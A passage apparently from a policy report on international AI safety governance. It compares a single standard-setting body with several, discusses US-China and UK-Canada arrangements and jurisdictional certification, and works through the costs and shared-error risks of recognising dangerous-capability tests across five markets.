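| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, strain national budgets |
| Speed and adaptability | Several bodies | A tariff deal took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 from 1986 |
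| Wide membership or strict rules | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Choice of forum | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN agency to another, then to the WTO |
| Coordination | Either | The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged gases that warm the climate |

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could do a lot of good, but a badly designed one could be worse than several, because it would be hard to reform and would get in the way of better efforts. For now, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies clashed or learned to work together.

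### How the arguments have held up

A single standard setter would probably save governments effort, though the existing work overlaps less than it seems to. By mid-2026 NIST, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code and Singapore's project in SC 42 all dealt with testing general-purpose models. A government that wanted a say in all four would need staff for each, and poorer countries already struggle to take part in ISO alone. However, the Network wrote for outside evaluators, while the EU wrote for developers with legal duties. The drafters also read each other's work. The Network built on NIST's draft and points evaluators to the EU code's requirement that results be valid and reproducible. Cihon and colleagues describe this kind of bottom-up coordination and warn that it can be slow, as it was for trade agreements, which took decades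 to merge into the WTO.

The record suggests that several standard setters work faster than one. SC 42 needed about four years for its management standard, while the Network finished its guide 20 months after its first meeting. That comparison is unfair to SC 42, because the guide covers much less and nobody outside the Network voted on it. The EU is a better test, because it gave one joint committee all the standards for high-risk AI. When the committee fell behind, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in every member state. A separate group of experts wrote the code for general-purpose models and finished in July 2025, fifteen months before the first of the committee's standards gained legal effect. If the committee had also had to write the code, frontier developers would probably still be waiting for detailed rules.

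SC 42 has 45 participating members and sets no limits on risk, which fits the argument that wide membership comes at the expense of strict rules. But the Network has only ten members and sets none either, so keeping a group small is not enough to make it strict. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 has few signatories and is not clearly enforceable. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

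A single voluntary standard would not stop companies from avoiding strict rules, because they could ignore it unless a government made it compulsory. Companies already choose which rules to accept. xAI signed one chapter of the EU's code, and Meta signed none. States also choose between forums, and Cihon and colleagues, who mostly discuss this kind of forum shopping, think it can help as well as harm. For example, the EU turned away from ISO/IEC 42001 because it wanted a text that protected individuals better.

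A central body with real authority would also need the support of the strongest states. The WTO had American backing, but President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Cihon and colleagues had already warned that a new institution may solve the wrong problem if the real one is rivalry between states.

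### Three groups that could write the standards

Without a single standard setter, somebody still has to decide which countries work together on what. Fort compared three possible groups in 2024: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, the United States and China together, and the members of SC 42. To be legitimate, a group must involve many kinds of people, resist capture by industry and have the support of the countries that matter. To be expert, it must know enough to write requirements that somebody can objectively check.

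In the Seoul group, the institutes would write standards for their own countries and could later submit them to SC 42. Fort hoped that other countries would copy these standards, and called this "the AISI effect". In the second group, the institutes would negotiate with a Chinese counterpart. If China did not want to negotiate with the United States and its allies together, it could talk to the United States alone. In SC 42, the institutes would advise their national standards bodies and perhaps send an expert to a working group.

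Fort wanted to use all three groups at once. Events have since tested several of the assumptions behind that plan.

| Expectation in 2024 | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds | The Network agreed on testing practice and left thresholds out |
| Cooperation between the institutes would deepen | They published a joint guide, but Washington for a time asked developers not to give Britain early access |
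| The United States and China could work on incident response plans | They agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents |
| The institutes would have their smallest role in SC 42 | Singapore used several institutes' work in its proposal there |

The dispute over access is the most serious problem for the Seoul group, because an institute that cannot examine the newest models has much less to contribute. Disagreement about thresholds is less serious, since countries can still develop a test together despite it. In October 2026 the American government dropped its request that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not share unreleased models with the British institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain can again test models before release, but the request showed that one member of the Network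 can try to stop another from doing so.

Fort chose a promising subject for the United States and China, whose presidents agreed on the incident channel in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing safety institutions could run it. But political leaders have done the negotiating so far, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

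The idea of separate tracks has therefore lasted better than Fort's plan for dividing the work. Keeping the tracks consistent is still difficult. For example, the White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while SC 42 writes standards for artificial intelligence.

### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition would let each country keep its own rules. Britain and Canada took a small step towards it in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promised to explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards. The full statement, which also appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, mentions interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. It does not commit either country to accepting the other's test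 results.

Regulators in other industries cannot inspect every foreign laboratory, so they rely on accreditation. An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Its assessors check the staff, equipment, methods and records, and whether anyone could improperly influence the results. Laboratories also test identical samples and compare their findings. Accreditation bodies check one another too, which gives a regulator in one country a reason to trust a laboratory in another.

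For AI, the identical sample could be one model with one set of tasks. The Singaporean and Korean institutes' scores for the same agent once differed by 23 points, and they would have to explain such a gap before either could expect automatic recognition. Assessors would also need to check a laboratory's security, since it might hold an unreleased model or questions about biological weapons.

Aviation shows that rival countries can recognise each other's approvals when they share minimum standards and keep the right to withdraw recognition. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how China accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the country that issued it meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO does not license pilots itself, but it audits how well each country supervises aviation.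 The United States also makes its own checks and can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short.

AI has no such minimum. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the British institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Governments could still recognise another country's measurements without accepting its judgement about whether a system is safe. For example, a British report might establish that a model completed 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks under stated conditions, and Canada could then decide for itself whether 40 percent was too high.

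A common format for reports would make this easier. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable file that would accompany an AI system, while each country would set its own legal limits. The paper cites as a precedent the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread through American government purchasing rules rather than a treaty. The file would cover bias, energy use and the origin of data, so it would need new fields for dangerous capabilities.

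### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify countries, and the countries would license companies:

1. The new body, an International AI Organization, sets minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into law. It might require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres.
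3. The organisation checks both the law and the country's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Suppose a company in an uncertified country makes software that reads medical scans. Certified countries would ban the software and any scanner that used it. A scanner manufacturer in a certified country would have to find another supplier or lose its export markets. The software company would then have a strong reason to ask its own government to seek certification.

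In a stricter version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to become certified itself. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each government would prefer to leave to others. In this version, the punishment would already be in every member's law, so governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it.

The system has a practical advantage over international inspections. National regulators would examine the companies, so developers' secrets could stay within their home countries. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies.

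Trager and colleagues cite encouraging results from similar systems. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries that comply with international rules against money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall in accidents, and the compliance figures don't measure money laundering itself, which is hard to observe. The figures show that countries will change their rules to keep access to trade and finance, but they are weaker evidence that the rules work.

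The trade threat would be hardest to use against the United States. Banning a small country's airline barely affects the American public, but banning American AI would cut other countries off from many of the best models and from products built with them. Trager and colleagues accept that the stricter version could collapse if a few key markets left. Software is also harder to stop at a border than a scanner.

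Countries would also have to agree on which models need a licence. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ training calculations as an example threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Mutual recognition is the more realistic first step, because two countries can try it without a new organisation or a common licensing law.

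### One model in five markets

An example shows what five governments would gain and lose by sharing a test. All the figures are assumptions, because laboratories rarely publish prices. A full test for dangerous capabilities costs $2 million and takes six weeks. Reading another laboratory's report costs a government $100,000 and takes one week. If the model is dangerous, a test misses the danger 20 percent of the time.

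| Arrangement | Total cost | Time if tests run one after another | Chance that every test misses, with independent errors | Chance that every test misses, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recognised test | $2.4 million | 7 weeks | 20% | 20% |
| Two recognised tests | $4.8 million | 13 weeks | 4% | 11% |
| Five separate tests | $10 million | 30 weeks | 0.03% | 10% |

A single test recognised in all the markets saves $7.6 million and 23 weeks. The time saving disappears if five laboratories can test at once, but that would require five expert teams and five secure copies of the model. A large developer could easily pay the extra cost, but a smaller one might decide not to enter some of the markets.

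The danger is that one mistake would mislead all five governments. If laboratories made errors independently, five tests would almost never all miss the same hazard. In practice, the laboratories may use the same questions, software and grading model, and so make the same errors. The last column is based on a 10 percent chance of a flaw that defeats every test. Without that flaw, each test misses about 11 percent of the time, so a single test still misses 20 percent of the time overall. The chance that all *n* tests miss is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11ⁿ. The second test cuts this chance from 20 percent to about 11 percent, and the next three together cut it by only about one percentage point more.

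Shared flaws are a realistic worry. In the Network's language tests, an automatic grader missed about half of one model's unacceptable Japanese answers. Any government relying on that grader would have missed them too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test's results beyond its specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

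Extra tests also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of five tests will do so about 23 percent of the time. Governments would need a way to settle conflicting results, or the strictest laboratory would in effect decide for everyone. Five separate tests protect all five markets only if the governments share what they find. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to cooperate if they know an institute will pass on its results, and that governments may hold back findings that affect national security.

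On these assumptions, the five governments should recognise two tests and share both reports. The laboratories should record their work in the same way but use different methods, such as automated hacking tasks in one and a human uplift study in the other. Two laboratories using the same questions and grader would provide little more protection than one.
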